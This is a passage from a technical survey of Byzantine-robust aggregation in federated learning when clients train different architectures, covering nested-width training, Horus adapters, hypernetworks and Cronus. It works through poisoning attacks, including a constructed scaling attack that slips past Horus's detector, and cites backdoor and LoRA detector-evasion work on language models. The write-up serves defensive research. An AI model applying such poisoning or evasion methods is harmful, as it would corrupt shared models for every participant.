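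Under both schemes, only the largest clients ever train the outermost weights. *FedRolex* (Alam, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead moves the block of units each round. In round $j$, a client that can hold a fraction $\beta$ of a layer's $K$ units receives units $j, j+1, \dots, j+\lfloor\beta K\rfloor-1$, wrapping round to the start after the last unit. The server again averages each parameter over the clients that trained it in that round and leaves untrained parameters unchanged. With very uneven data, FedRolex reached 69.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.90% for HeteroFL.

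All three experiments mixed clients of different widths, and all the clients were honest.

### Twenty clients, four of them Byzantine

A federation of 20 clients might have 13 that are honest and narrow, three that are honest and wide, and four that are Byzantine and claim to be wide. All 20 train the inner parameters, so attackers make up 20% of the clients there, which even Bulyan tolerates. Only seven clients train the outer parameters, and four of them (57%) are attackers, a share beyond the breakdown point of any rule that relies on an honest majority.

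Suppose the honest updates to some parameter are all close to 1 and the attackers send −5.

| Parameter | Values the server compares | Byzantine share | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | sixteen near 1, four at −5 | 20% | near 1 |
| Outer, holders only | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, four at −5 | 57% | −5 |
| Outer, missing entries as zeros | thirteen at 0, then the same seven | 20% | 0 |

Krum does no better on the outer block. With seven vectors it can allow for at most two attackers, so it scores each vector by adding up the distances to its three nearest neighbours. The four attackers send identical vectors, so each gets a score of zero, the best possible.

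If the narrow clients have half the full width, the outer parameters make up three quarters of the weights in each hidden layer. Attackers can be a majority of the clients that train these parameters even when they are a small share of the federation. Adding 80 more honest narrow clients would reduce the attackers to 4% of the federation, but they would still be four of the seven clients that train the outer weights.

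In the last row of the table, the server fills the gaps with zeros so that all vectors have full length. The thirteen zeros always occupy the middle of the sorted list, whatever the other seven clients send, so the median is zero. The attackers lose their influence, but so do the honest wide clients, and the outer parameters keep their initial values throughout training. (If clients send weights instead of changes, zero-filling is worse, because the median then sets the outer weights to zero.) *CA-HFP* (2026), a method for clients that train pruned models, fills missing entries from the current global model, which amounts to a zero update. That is reasonable when the server averages, since seven honest wide clients out of 20 would still move an outer weight by 35% of their average update, but a median would leave the weight unchanged.

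A trimmed mean that drops the four largest and four smallest of the 20 values fails in the same way. It removes the four attackers' values at one end and the three honest values and a zero at the other, leaving twelve zeros.

FjORD's main experiments split devices equally among five tiers, with maximum widths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only 40% of devices could train parameters beyond width 0.6, so under a zero-filled median those parameters would never change. They make up about 7 million of the 11 million parameters in the residual network that Horváth and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. If the server counted only the devices that held each parameter, the outermost 4 million would depend on the top fifth of devices, and attackers making up 10% of the federation could be half of that tier.

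### Small cohorts make it worse

Sampling reduces these numbers further. Even when all clients have the same width, attackers can make up half or more of a sample. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server samples ten per round, this happens in about 2.5% of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round in 100 is about 92%. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that a single such round can destroy the whole training run. Some defences, such as *FAROS* (2026), which targets hidden triggers planted in the model, assume an honest majority in every sample.

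Suppose 20 of the 100 clients are full-width and ten are sampled per round as before, which is the sampling rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments of all three nested-width papers. The outermost parameters get two trainers per round on average, but they get none in about 10% of rounds and exactly one in about 27%. No rule can protect a parameter in a round with one trainer, because the median of a single value is that value. If one of the full-width clients, or 1% of the federation, is Byzantine, it has about a 74% chance of being the only trainer of the outermost parameters in at least one of 100 rounds, and in such a round it can set them to any values.

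### An attack on rarely trained parameters

The closest direct study of this weakness is *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which considers recommendation systems that learn a short vector for each item, such as a film or a game. Each user's device keeps a private vector for that user, and the product of the two vectors predicts how much the user will like the item. A device can compute useful updates only for items its user has interacted with.

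They call aggregation sparse if at least one parameter can get useful updates from only some clients, and dense if all clients can update every parameter. Aggregation in nested-width training is sparse by this definition.

Averaging zeros for all the absent users would drag every item towards no change, so they run each robust rule separately for each item, over the users who have interacted with it. An item with $d$ honest users then has its own breakdown point. If $\tilde n$ malicious clients all send updates for it, a rule with breakdown point $\alpha$ loses its guarantee when

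$$\frac{\tilde n}{d+\tilde n}>\alpha,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d<\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n .$$

For the median, $\alpha$ is one half, and the condition is simply that the attackers outnumber the item's honest users. The remaining step is to count such items. Popularity usually has a long tail, and Zhang and colleagues model the probability that an item has $x$ users as $Cx^{-\beta}$. Integrating over the tail gives their proposition: attackers can break at least a fraction

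$$1-\frac{C}{\beta-1}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n\right)^{1-\beta}$$

of all items.

Their figures for Steam, a dataset of computer games with 3,753 users, show how large that fraction can be. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, and the average game has only about 22. An attacker who controls 5% of the clients has 197 of them, and each can send a false gradient for every game. These clients could therefore supply about 90% of the updates for the average game.

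Their attack, Spattack, exploits this. In its strongest version, the malicious clients know all the honest gradients and send reversed gradients for every item. The table gives the percentage of users for whom the trained system ranked a held-out item among the top ten of 101 candidates. Random ranking would give about 10%. Without attackers or defences, the figure was 69.3% on Steam and 46.3% on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings.

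| Rule | Steam, 1% malicious | Steam, 5% | MovieLens-1M, 1% | MovieLens-1M, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.8 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 13.7 |
| Median | 23.2 | 5.7 | 44.2 | 9.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 25.0 | 5.8 | 41.5 | 8.6 |
| Krum | 21.2 | 5.7 | 35.9 | 9.3 |
| Norm limit | 13.2 | 13.0 | 44.7 | 21.0 |

The number of attackers relative to interactions per item explains most of this pattern. On Steam, 1% of clients is 37 attackers, more than the average game's 22 interactions. On MovieLens-1M, 1% is 61 attackers, well below the average film's 270 interactions, and the median is barely affected. At 5% there are 317 attackers, and the median collapses. Once attackers are the majority, the median does worse than the plain mean, because the mean still dilutes the false gradients with honest ones.

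The attackers do not need to know much either. On MovieLens-1M, 5% of clients sending identical random noise brought the median's score down to 8.9%. On a smaller film dataset, the same share caused a relative drop of only 6%, but 10% of clients caused a drop of 94%. The attack also succeeded when malicious clients updated no more items than the most active honest user, so a defence that looked for unusually busy accounts would probably have missed them.

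These experiments included attackers, but every client used the same kind of recommender, so applying the result to nested widths is an inference. The breakdown point is calculated the same way regardless of why a client lacks a parameter, but the consequences may differ. A recommender has thousands of separately exposed items, while a nested federation has a handful of tiers, and the top tier may be large. In a second device mix that Horváth and colleagues tried, 60% of clients could train the full model. Narrow clients also never use the outer weights during training, so a poisoned outer block would not affect them directly. It would affect honest wide clients, whose updates to the inner weights depend on the outer ones, and anyone who later receives the full model from the server.

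### A separate rule for each architecture

The same count applies when the server runs a separate rule for each architecture, as in the earlier example with two families of five clients, except that group size replaces coverage.

| Clients in the group, or trainers of the parameter | Median tolerates | Krum tolerates | Bulyan tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
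| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

With nested widths, grouping clients by width weakens the defence. In the example with 20 clients, the attackers controlled the outer weights but were a harmless minority on the inner ones. If the server aggregates the wide clients separately, the attackers are also four of the seven clients training the inner weights, so they control the entire wide model.

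Attackers who can choose what architecture to report will choose a small group. The median therefore protects every group only if the total number of Byzantine clients is less than half the size of the smallest group. With 100 clients and a smallest group of four, two attackers can break the guarantee. If the smallest group has one client, a single attacker can break it, so the breakdown point of the whole system is $1/n$, the same as for the plain mean.

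When a group contains only one client, the server has no other update to compare with that client's, so it must either accept the update or discard it. Accepting it is harmless but pointless if the result goes back only to that client. Discarding such updates excludes every honest participant with an unusual network, which may well include a hospital with a specialised model.

### Possible remedies

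The easiest attack in the example is to falsely claim to be wide, so the server could verify capacity. In HeteroFL, the server receives information about clients' capabilities and assigns widths accordingly. Horváth and colleagues suggest sorting devices by their specifications or by running the model on them as a benchmark, though for efficiency rather than security. A benchmark would stop an attacker from passing off a thousand simulated watches as powerful machines, but not from renting four powerful machines. Verification helps most when honest wide clients are plentiful and the attackers' hardware is no better than average, since attackers would then be about as common among the clients training the outer weights as among those training the other weights.

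A simpler rule is to require minimum coverage. If the server expects at most $f$ Byzantine clients, it can apply the median to a parameter only when at least $2f+1$ clients have trained it, and leave it unchanged otherwise. With $f=4$ the threshold is nine, so the seven wide clients are too few, and the outer weights stay frozen until at least two more honest wide clients join. This is safe, but it can leave much of the model untrained in many rounds. If the server samples ten of 100 clients and a fifth are full-width, even a threshold of three, which tolerates one attacker, would let the outermost weights train in only about a third of rounds.

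Rotating the sub-models, as FedRolex does, lets narrow clients train the outer units. On its own, this mostly changes which weights are left to the wide clients in each round. All the half-width clients hold the same block in any one round, so only the wide clients train the other three quarters of the weights in a hidden layer, and attackers can wait for each weight to become exposed. Half-width clients never train some weights in any round. For example, with two neighbouring layers of 100 units and blocks of 50, unit 1 of the first layer and unit 51 of the second are never in the block together, so no half-width client trains the weight between them.

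It would be better to give the narrow clients different blocks in the same round. Federated Dropout, an older method that Alam and colleagues used for comparison, picks each client's units at random. In the running example, each weight would have an average of 3.25 of the thirteen narrow clients, plus the three honest wide ones, against four attackers. The average Byzantine share would fall to about 39%, although roughly one weight in eight would still lack an honest majority in a given round. With honest clients and very uneven data, however, Federated Dropout reached only 46.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17 points below HeteroFL.

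There is some evidence that sending random parts of a model weakens crude attacks. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, have each client send a random $M$ of its $D$ parameters, and prove for linear models that this scales the expected energy of an attacker's noise by $M/D$. Their attackers add noise regardless of which parameters the server has picked, and they acknowledge that an attacker who sees the selection could adapt to it. Their clients also all train the same model.

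The last remedy is memory across rounds. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, have the server store a running average $m_i$ of each client's gradients and apply the robust rule to all $n$ of these in every round, including those of clients it did not sample. If $p$ is the probability of sampling a client and $g_i$ its new gradient, the update is

$$m_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha p)\,m_i+\alpha g_i$$

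for a sampled client, with the last term left out for the others. Old contributions fade gradually, and the rule always sees the Byzantine share of the whole federation, even when attackers dominate the current sample. With 20% Byzantine clients and 10% participation, this gave better accuracy than the existing methods they compared. The test had attackers and a single architecture. An earlier approach, *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023), limits the length of the differences between successive gradients, so that a bad round can do only bounded damage. It leaves non-uniform and arbitrary participation as an open problem, and on the outer weights of a nested model participation is about as non-uniform as it can be.

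Memory can correct for a round that happens to sample too many attackers, but the attackers' majority on the outer weights in the example is permanent. If the server stores the latest update from all seven wide clients, four of those updates will be false. A narrow client with a fixed block never sends updates for the outer weights, so the server has none to store. Memory would be more useful with varied blocks, because over time most clients would have contributed to most parameters.

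*FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a defence for nested widths. It assumes that clients report their own widths and that some clients are malicious. The server uses each client's earlier updates to fill the gaps in its current one. It then measures how far each completed update lies from a similarly completed global update, clusters these distances, and removes the clients in the most distant cluster. After an attack, the server can roll the model back and rebuild it from stored updates. Wang and colleagues report a 12% improvement in detection over leading methods in trials with three kinds of poisoning.

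That figure is for detection in general, not for attackers who concentrate on the outer weights, where the reference may be unreliable. In the example, the plain average of the seven outer updates is about −2.4. The attackers at −5 are closer to it than the honest clients at 1, so a test based on distance from that average would remove the honest clients. No published experiment appears to have tested this attack on nested-width training.

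A server with its own trustworthy data doesn't have to rely on a majority of clients, because it can check whether a proposed change to the outer weights improves the model. *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) lets a language model examine the clients' weights, write the aggregation rule as a short program, and test candidates on 500 labelled images. With three malicious clients out of ten, it excluded from the first round on every client that had reversed its update. In one run without the images, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 38.8%. *FedReason* also tested clients of different widths, but separately from the attacks.

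## Horus and other methods that give all clients a shared component

Clients with different networks can still exchange parameters if each adds a component of the same shape. Each client sends only this component to the server and keeps the rest of its model, the backbone, private. The vectors the server receives then have equal length and start each round from the same values, so it can run Krum or the median on them without modification.

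The simplest shared component is a complete small model. In *Federated Model Heterogeneous Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2024), every client trains its own network alongside a small one from the server, and returns only the small one. *Bridging Model Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Uncertainty-based Asymmetrical Reciprocity Learning* (2024) is similar and uses the image classifier ResNet-18 as the small model in its main experiments. Its server can combine the small models with any rule that needs no data, which in principle includes the robust rules.

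Sharing a component does not guarantee that clients learn from each other. Yi, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *pFedLoRA*, compared several methods on ten honest clients with five different convolutional networks. Two older methods that share a small model reached 30.48% and 80.20% on CIFAR-10, while clients that trained alone reached 96.53%. (Each client held only two of the ten classes, which makes training alone easy.)

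### Adapters as a common format

LoRA adapters are smaller than a complete model. Researchers developed them for fine-tuning large language models. The client freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W'=W+BA,\qquad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r}.$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than either. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 8,000. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter doesn't affect the layer's output at first.

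Yi and colleagues' adapter is a two-layer network of fixed shape that sits beside each client's own final layers and takes the same internal features as input. In each round, a client first freezes the adapter it received and trains its own network so that both the adapter and its own final layers classify well. It then freezes its network, trains the adapter and sends it to the server for averaging. The first step helps with matching coordinates because it pushes every private network towards features that the shared adapter can use.

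The gains over training alone were small. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 72.53% to 73.58% with ten clients and from 53.04% to 53.95% with 100. These experiments had different architectures but no attackers.

### How Horus works

Horus, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in August 2025, combines adapters with a test for poisoning. To decide where to put the adapters, they trained ten clients with convolutional or recurrent networks, poisoned some of them, and applied a singular value decomposition to each $A$ and $B$. The decomposition splits a matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. They then measured the share of the total strength in the five strongest directions.

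Adapters in the first layer and the final classifier were steadier across clients than those in a middle layer, and matrix $A$ was steadier than $B$. In the example Zhang and colleagues plot, the five strongest directions of $A$ always accounted for more than 90% of the total, and their share was lower for two poisoned clients than for an honest one. For $B$, the share fluctuated in both honest and poisoned clients. A comparison with one honest client is weak evidence, but they report the same pattern across datasets, architectures and attacks. Horus therefore puts adapters only in the first layer and the classifier, and uses only $A$ to detect attackers.

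However many inputs a layer has, an $A$ of rank $r$ has $r$ singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$, so clients with different architectures produce lists of the same length. The server converts each list into shares and computes two quantities, the spectral entropy $\mathcal H$ and the top-$k$ energy ratio $R_k$:

$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \mathcal H=-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log p_i,\qquad R_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i.$$

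In the main experiments $r=8$ and $k=5$. If all eight directions are equally strong, the entropy is $\log 8\approx2.08$ and the ratio is 0.625. If one direction holds everything, they are 0 and 1. Some attacks spread their changes over many directions, which raises the entropy, and others concentrate them, which lowers it. The score of client $c$ counts a deviation either way from the round's average:

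$$S_c=\lambda\,\bigl|(1-R_k)-\mu_R\bigr|+(1-\lambda)\left|\frac{\mathcal H-\mu_{\mathcal H}}{s_{\mathcal H}}\right|.$$

$\mu_R$ is the average of $1-R_k$ over the round's clients, $\mu_{\mathcal H}$ and $s_{\mathcal H}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Concentrated attacks were easiest to resist at $\lambda=0.7$ and dispersed ones at $\lambda=0.3$, but the server's operator doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

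The two terms are also on different scales. If every ratio is above 0.9, as in the plotted example, the first term adds at most 0.07 to the score at $\lambda=0.7$, while the second adds 0.3 for a client whose entropy is one standard deviation from the mean. Entropy therefore probably determines the outcome in most cases, even when $\lambda$ gives the ratio more weight.

The server excludes clients whose scores reach a chosen percentile of the round's scores, for example the 95th. To combine the remaining adapters, which differ in size, it pads every matrix with zeros to the largest size, giving $\tilde A_c$, and keeps a mask $M_c$ that is 1 for real entries and 0 for padding. It then averages only the real entries, as in HeteroFL.

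Horus also gives more weight to clients that agree with the previous round. If $v_c$ is the strongest input direction of client $c$'s matrix and $v_g$ is the global direction from the round before, then

$$\alpha_c=\bigl|\langle v_c,v_g\rangle\bigr|,\qquad \bar A=\frac{\sum_c\alpha_c\,(\tilde A_c\odot M_c)}{\sum_c\alpha_c\,M_c},$$

where $\odot$ and the division work entry by entry. The server treats $B$ in the same way, with separate weights. It sends both averages back, and each client trims them to fit its own layers.

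### Results against attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested Horus with attackers and different architectures together, which no other experiment in this section did. Ten clients each trained a convolutional or recurrent network for 200 rounds, and 20% of them attacked from round 20 onwards. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), each divided among the clients at three levels of unevenness.

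The experiments used six attacks. In label flipping, attackers train on false labels. "A Little Is Enough" is the attack used in the *PRODIGY* experiments. Min-max and min-sum push a malicious update as far out as possible while keeping its distances to the honest updates within the range of their distances to one another. Fang and AGR-tailored are designed to defeat particular aggregation rules.

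The eight competing defences received padded versions of the clients' models. Five were Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. The other three were DnC, which searches for outliers along the main directions of variation; FLDetector, which checks whether a client's updates are consistent over time; and LASA, which filters updates layer by layer.

Horus came first in 49 of the 54 combinations of dataset, attack and unevenness, and second in the other five. Its average lead over the best competitor was 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.29 on CIFAR-100 and 1.43 on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over the clients' models and measured on a test set that covers all classes.

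| Dataset and attack | Data | Krum | Median | Best competitor | Horus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, A Little Is Enough | least uneven | 36.46 | 40.90 | 48.39 (DnC) | 50.26 |
| CIFAR-10, min-max | most uneven | 27.77 | 29.02 | 31.95 (LASA) | 33.69 |
| CIFAR-100, min-sum | most uneven | 16.57 | 17.34 | 17.80 (Bulyan) | 25.40 |
| CIFAR-100, Fang | least uneven | 24.24 | 25.26 | 29.00 (LASA) | 29.13 |
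| Fashion-MNIST, A Little Is Enough | least uneven | 59.32 | 57.49 | 63.09 (LASA) | 67.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, min-max | most uneven | 47.31 | 49.15 | 51.68 (Bulyan) | 50.86 |

Some of these leads are too small to mean much, particularly because Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. Bulyan was also at a disadvantage, since it needs at least 11 clients to tolerate two attackers but had only ten.

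The larger difficulty is that the competing methods combined whole padded models across convolutional and recurrent networks. This may well damage honest models even without an attack, because the padded coordinates don't correspond. Horus exchanges only two small adapters, about 0.05 megabytes per round for a convolutional client. Sharing less seems to help a great deal. In an ablation under the Fang attack on CIFAR-10, a variant that shared all parameters of the first and last layers scored 12.94 points higher than one that shared every layer in full.

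This argument would also favour sharing nothing at all, since nobody can poison a client that trains alone. Zhang and colleagues' results support Horus over padded aggregation, but they do not report how well clients would have done training alone, so it is unclear whether a client under attack gains anything by taking part.

The ablations support the choice of $A$. In the same setting, Horus reached 48.37% accuracy, compared with 37.60% when the server scored $B$ and 39.77% when it scored both matrices. Without weighting by direction, accuracy fell to 45.43%, below the 47.75% of LASA, the best competitor in that setting. In a separate comparison focused on aggregation, Horus was also more accurate on the all-class test set than seven methods for varied clients, including HeteroFL, FjORD and FedRolex.

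### Attacks that leave the score unchanged

With ten clients, a cut at the 95th percentile removes exactly one client per round, barring ties. At least one attacker therefore gets through if two clients attack, and the server discards an honest client's contribution if none do. Zhang and colleagues offer the 95th percentile only as an example, and the 80th would remove two clients. But choosing the percentile well requires a good estimate of the number of attackers, just as Krum requires $f$.

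A more serious weakness is that the score depends only on the relative sizes of $A$'s singular values. Multiplying $A$ by 100 leaves it unchanged, and $B$ doesn't affect it. The weights $\alpha_c$ depend only on direction, so they don't detect the scaling either. Because they use an absolute value, they also give a matrix and its negative the same weight, and so cannot detect a change of sign, even though Zhang and colleagues intended the weighting to resist attacks that flip an update's direction.

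Suppose one of ten clients is Byzantine. It trains honestly, then sends its $A$ unchanged together with $-17B$. Its score and weights are the same as if it had been honest. In most rounds the cut will remove one of the nine honest clients instead. If the remaining eight send roughly the same $B$ with roughly equal weights, the server computes

$$\frac{8B-17B}{9}=-B.$$

Every client then receives an adapter that does the opposite of what the honest clients learned. The attack works for the same reason that one client can control the result of federated averaging, so the worst-case breakdown point of Horus is $1/n$, the same as for the mean. A limit on the norm of $BA$ would stop this version of the attack, but Horus has no such limit.

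None of the six tested attacks exploits this weakness. The AGR-tailored attack targets a known aggregation rule, but Zhang and colleagues describe no version that targets their score. An attacker could also aim for a score near zero by giving $A$ the round's average entropy and ratio. If convolutional and recurrent clients typically have different singular values, that average lies between the two groups. The attacker would then look more normal than any honest client, which is how the false network between two families beat Krum.

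Checking the two matrices separately is a weakness in other systems too, because only their product, $BA$, affects the model. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026), Dong, Xu and colleagues exploited this weakness to get past three detectors, but they did not test Horus. Their federations had ten clients, two of them malicious, and fine-tuned a single language model. The threat model in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) therefore measures an attacker's effect on a layer by the change in $BA$.

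Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately can fail even when all clients are honest. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client has $A=B=1$ while another has $A=B=-1$. Both products are 1, but the averages of $A$ and $B$ are 0, so the combined adapter has no effect. A common starting point in each round makes such sign differences unlikely, but it cannot make the padded coordinates mean the same thing across clients.

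In the classifier, the rows of $B$ correspond across clients, because row 3 contributes to the score for class 3 in every network, but the columns of $A$ do not. Column 5 multiplies the fifth feature of each private backbone, and the fifth feature of a convolutional network is unrelated to that of a recurrent one. In the first layer, even the inputs differ. A convolutional layer typically works on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, whereas a recurrent network that takes a CIFAR-10 picture row by row receives 96 numbers at a time. The mask keeps the padding out of the average, but the server still averages the 27 columns that both matrices have as though they matched. The private networks in the method of Yi and colleagues can adjust to the shared adapter, but a backbone cannot if it stays frozen, as LoRA normally requires.

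### A shared backbone with private heads

The reverse arrangement shares the backbone and keeps the last layer private. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, assume that the data of each honest client $i$ follow

$$Y=H_i\,\phi_\theta(X)+\text{noise},$$

where the representation $\phi_\theta$ is common to all honest clients and the linear head $H_i$ belongs to one. In each round, a client fits its head to one batch of data, computes a gradient for $\theta$ on a second batch, and sends a running average of its gradients. The server combines these with a robust rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean.

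Private heads can absorb much of the difference between clients' data, so the honest gradients for the backbone become more alike and robust aggregation becomes easier. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Toso and colleagues bound the average squared prediction error by

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}+(1+\kappa+\kappa^2)\left(\frac{c\,d_\theta}{\tau|S|}+\frac{\sigma^2 d_H}{\tau}\right)+\left(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{|S|}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T}.$$

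Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\tau$ the number of examples per batch, $|S|$ the number of honest clients and $\kappa$ the robustness coefficient of the rule. $\Delta_0$ measures the initial error, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ measure label and gradient noise, $d_\theta$ is the number of backbone parameters, and $c$ depends on the scale of the data. Every term shrinks towards zero as the clients train longer on more data, and no term remains for differences between clients.

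The guarantee needs strong assumptions: one representation suits every honest client, training starts close to it, and each client fits its head exactly. The rule's $\kappa$ must also be small, which limits the share of attackers. The bound is too loose to predict accuracy in practice because $d_H$, the larger of the backbone and head parameter counts, is much larger than $\tau$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backbone has at least 300,000 parameters and each client has 500 training images, so $d_H/\tau$ is above 600.

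The experiments included attackers but used only one backbone architecture. On CIFAR-10, each round combined updates from 50 honest clients, each with images from two classes, and five Byzantine clients. The attackers either used "A Little Is Enough" or copied one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. When a version of Krum that first mixes neighbouring updates was used against the copying attack, a single common model reached 46.39% accuracy and the version with private heads reached 88.50%. On handwritten characters, with one writer per client, the corresponding accuracies were 70.34% and 92.43%.

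The CIFAR-10 comparison overstates how much private heads improve robustness, because each head only had to separate its own client's two classes, while the common model had to separate all ten. In Yi and colleagues' experiment with 100 clients and two classes each, clients that trained alone averaged about 92% accuracy. The networks and training differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that private heads would have helped a great deal even without an attack. As with Horus, they also raise doubt about whether a client gains by joining.

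The gains were smaller in a test on exam results from 139 schools. Again with Krum, and with 20 honest schools and five attackers per round, private heads reduced the mean squared error from 0.761 to 0.632 under "A Little Is Enough" and from 0.653 to 0.630 under the copying attack. Predicting each school's average gave an error of 0.883, so the models had learned something useful about individual pupils.

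The method doesn't help clients whose backbones differ, since the gradients for $\theta$ must still match coordinate by coordinate.

### A shared network that generates the weights

A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Litany and colleagues share a graph hypernetwork, which takes an architecture as input in the form of a graph, with layers as nodes and the flow of data as edges. It first computes a vector $h_v$ for each layer $v$ and refines it six times using the vectors of the layers that feed into it:

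$$h_v\leftarrow g\Bigl(Ph_v+Q\sum_{u\to v}h_u+b\Bigr),$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function and $P$, $Q$ and $b$ are learned separately for each step. A small network for the layer's type, such as a convolution of a certain size, then turns $h_v$ into that layer's weights.

Each client uses the shared hypernetwork to generate weights for its own architecture, measures the error on its own data, and adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce that error. The client then sends the adjusted hypernetwork to the server, which averages the copies from all clients. All clients therefore send vectors of equal length with a common starting point, and no client has to reveal its architecture.

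Litany and colleagues tested the hypernetwork on four convolutional networks with different depths and connections, split evenly among the clients. It helped most when clients had little data. With 16 clients on CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 21.5% when each client trained alone. With four clients, who each had four times as much data, it was 52.5%, compared with 50.1%. Using one architecture for all clients would still have been much more accurate, at over 70% in both cases. The hypernetwork also provided a good starting point for an architecture not used in training.

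The clients' architectures must draw on the same set of layer types, ten in these experiments. Networks with no layer types in common would learn little from each other, so the method suits variants of one architecture family better than a mixture of convolutional and recurrent networks.

All the clients were honest, and the server used a plain average. Krum or the median could replace the average, but coverage would again be a problem, because only clients with a given layer type train the small network that generates it. With 16 clients and four architectures, only four clients would train the network for a layer type found in one architecture, and the median could not tolerate two attackers among them. Attackers with other architectures could also send false changes for that type, and the server could not easily catch them because the architectures are secret.

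*How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (2022) presents an attack on a related design, in which the server keeps the hypernetwork and sends each client only its generated weights. Each client's update starts from a different point, so the server must adapt robust rules before using them. The design of Litany and colleagues avoids this problem, but a false change to their hypernetwork can affect every layer of every client's network, whereas a poisoned Horus adapter enters only two layers. A server with some labelled images could at least test each hypernetwork before averaging, by generating a network of its choice and checking how well that network classifies the images.

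## Cronus: combining predictions instead of parameters

The methods so far all compare or combine weights, whether of a whole network, an adapter or a hypernetwork. In 2019 Hongyan Chang, Virat Shejwalkar, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr proposed in *Cronus* that clients keep their weights private and send predictions instead. The paper introduced the use of a robust aggregation rule on predictions, which a server can compare even when they come from different architectures.

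### One round of Cronus

The method needs a public dataset that every client holds, for example 10,000 unlabelled images. Each client first trains its own network locally on its private data. It then runs the network on every public example and sends the server the resulting class probabilities. For each example, the server combines the clients' probability vectors with a robust rule. It returns the combined predictions, and each client trains further on its private data and on the public examples, using the combined predictions as labels for the public examples. The cycle then repeats from the prediction step.

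Training on the combined predictions is knowledge distillation with the whole federation as the teacher. Cronus has no global model, and its server never overwrites a client's weights. An attacker can therefore influence an honest client only through the labels on the public examples, and the client also trains on its own correctly labelled data.

Predictions can be a larger message than weights. For Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, Chang and colleagues used a network with 717,924 parameters, while predictions on the 10,000 public examples come to a million numbers. Using a random 2,000 of those examples in each round cut the message to 200,000 numbers and lowered accuracy only from 89.6% to 88.4%.

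### Why predictions can be compared

The third entry of a prediction is the probability of class 3, whether a convolutional or a recurrent network produced it. The order, number and scale of the hidden units do not change what the entry represents.

Among the toy networks, A and both of its honest copies return (6, 2) for the inputs 2 and −2. The malicious copy was the closest to A in parameter space, but its predictions are at a squared distance of 16 from A's.

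Comparing outputs also defeats the attack that placed a false network between two families. That network returns (8, 0), at a squared distance of 8 from every honest client's output. If the server ran Krum on the outputs, each of the eight honest clients would have seven others at distance 0. Krum scores each client on only its six nearest neighbours, so all eight would score 0, and an attacker could match that score only by sending the honest outputs.

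A client's model could still behave well on the public inputs and badly elsewhere, but this would not matter in Cronus because nobody else adopts that client's model. Differences in the clients' data are a more serious problem, since they also make honest clients' models predict differently.

### Dimension and error

Chang and colleagues also chose predictions because many robust rules become less accurate as vectors get longer. A prediction over ten classes has ten entries, while a network may have millions of parameters, so predictions have this advantage even when all clients share an architecture.

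Suppose honest vectors have $d$ entries, each varying independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. An honest vector's typical distance from the mean is $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is 100 when $\sigma=1$ and $d=10{,}000$. If a tenth of the clients send vectors that are 100 from the mean in the same direction, none is unusually far away, but they move the average by 10. With $d=10$, attackers at the typical honest distance move it by about 0.3.

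Medians do not solve this. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median can err by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Byzantine fraction, even when the honest vectors follow a normal distribution. More honest samples do not remove this error. If the only assumption is that the honest variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the best achievable error is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, regardless of $d$.

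*Cronus* lists these rates, without constants:

| Rule | Breakdown point | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/n$ | unlimited |
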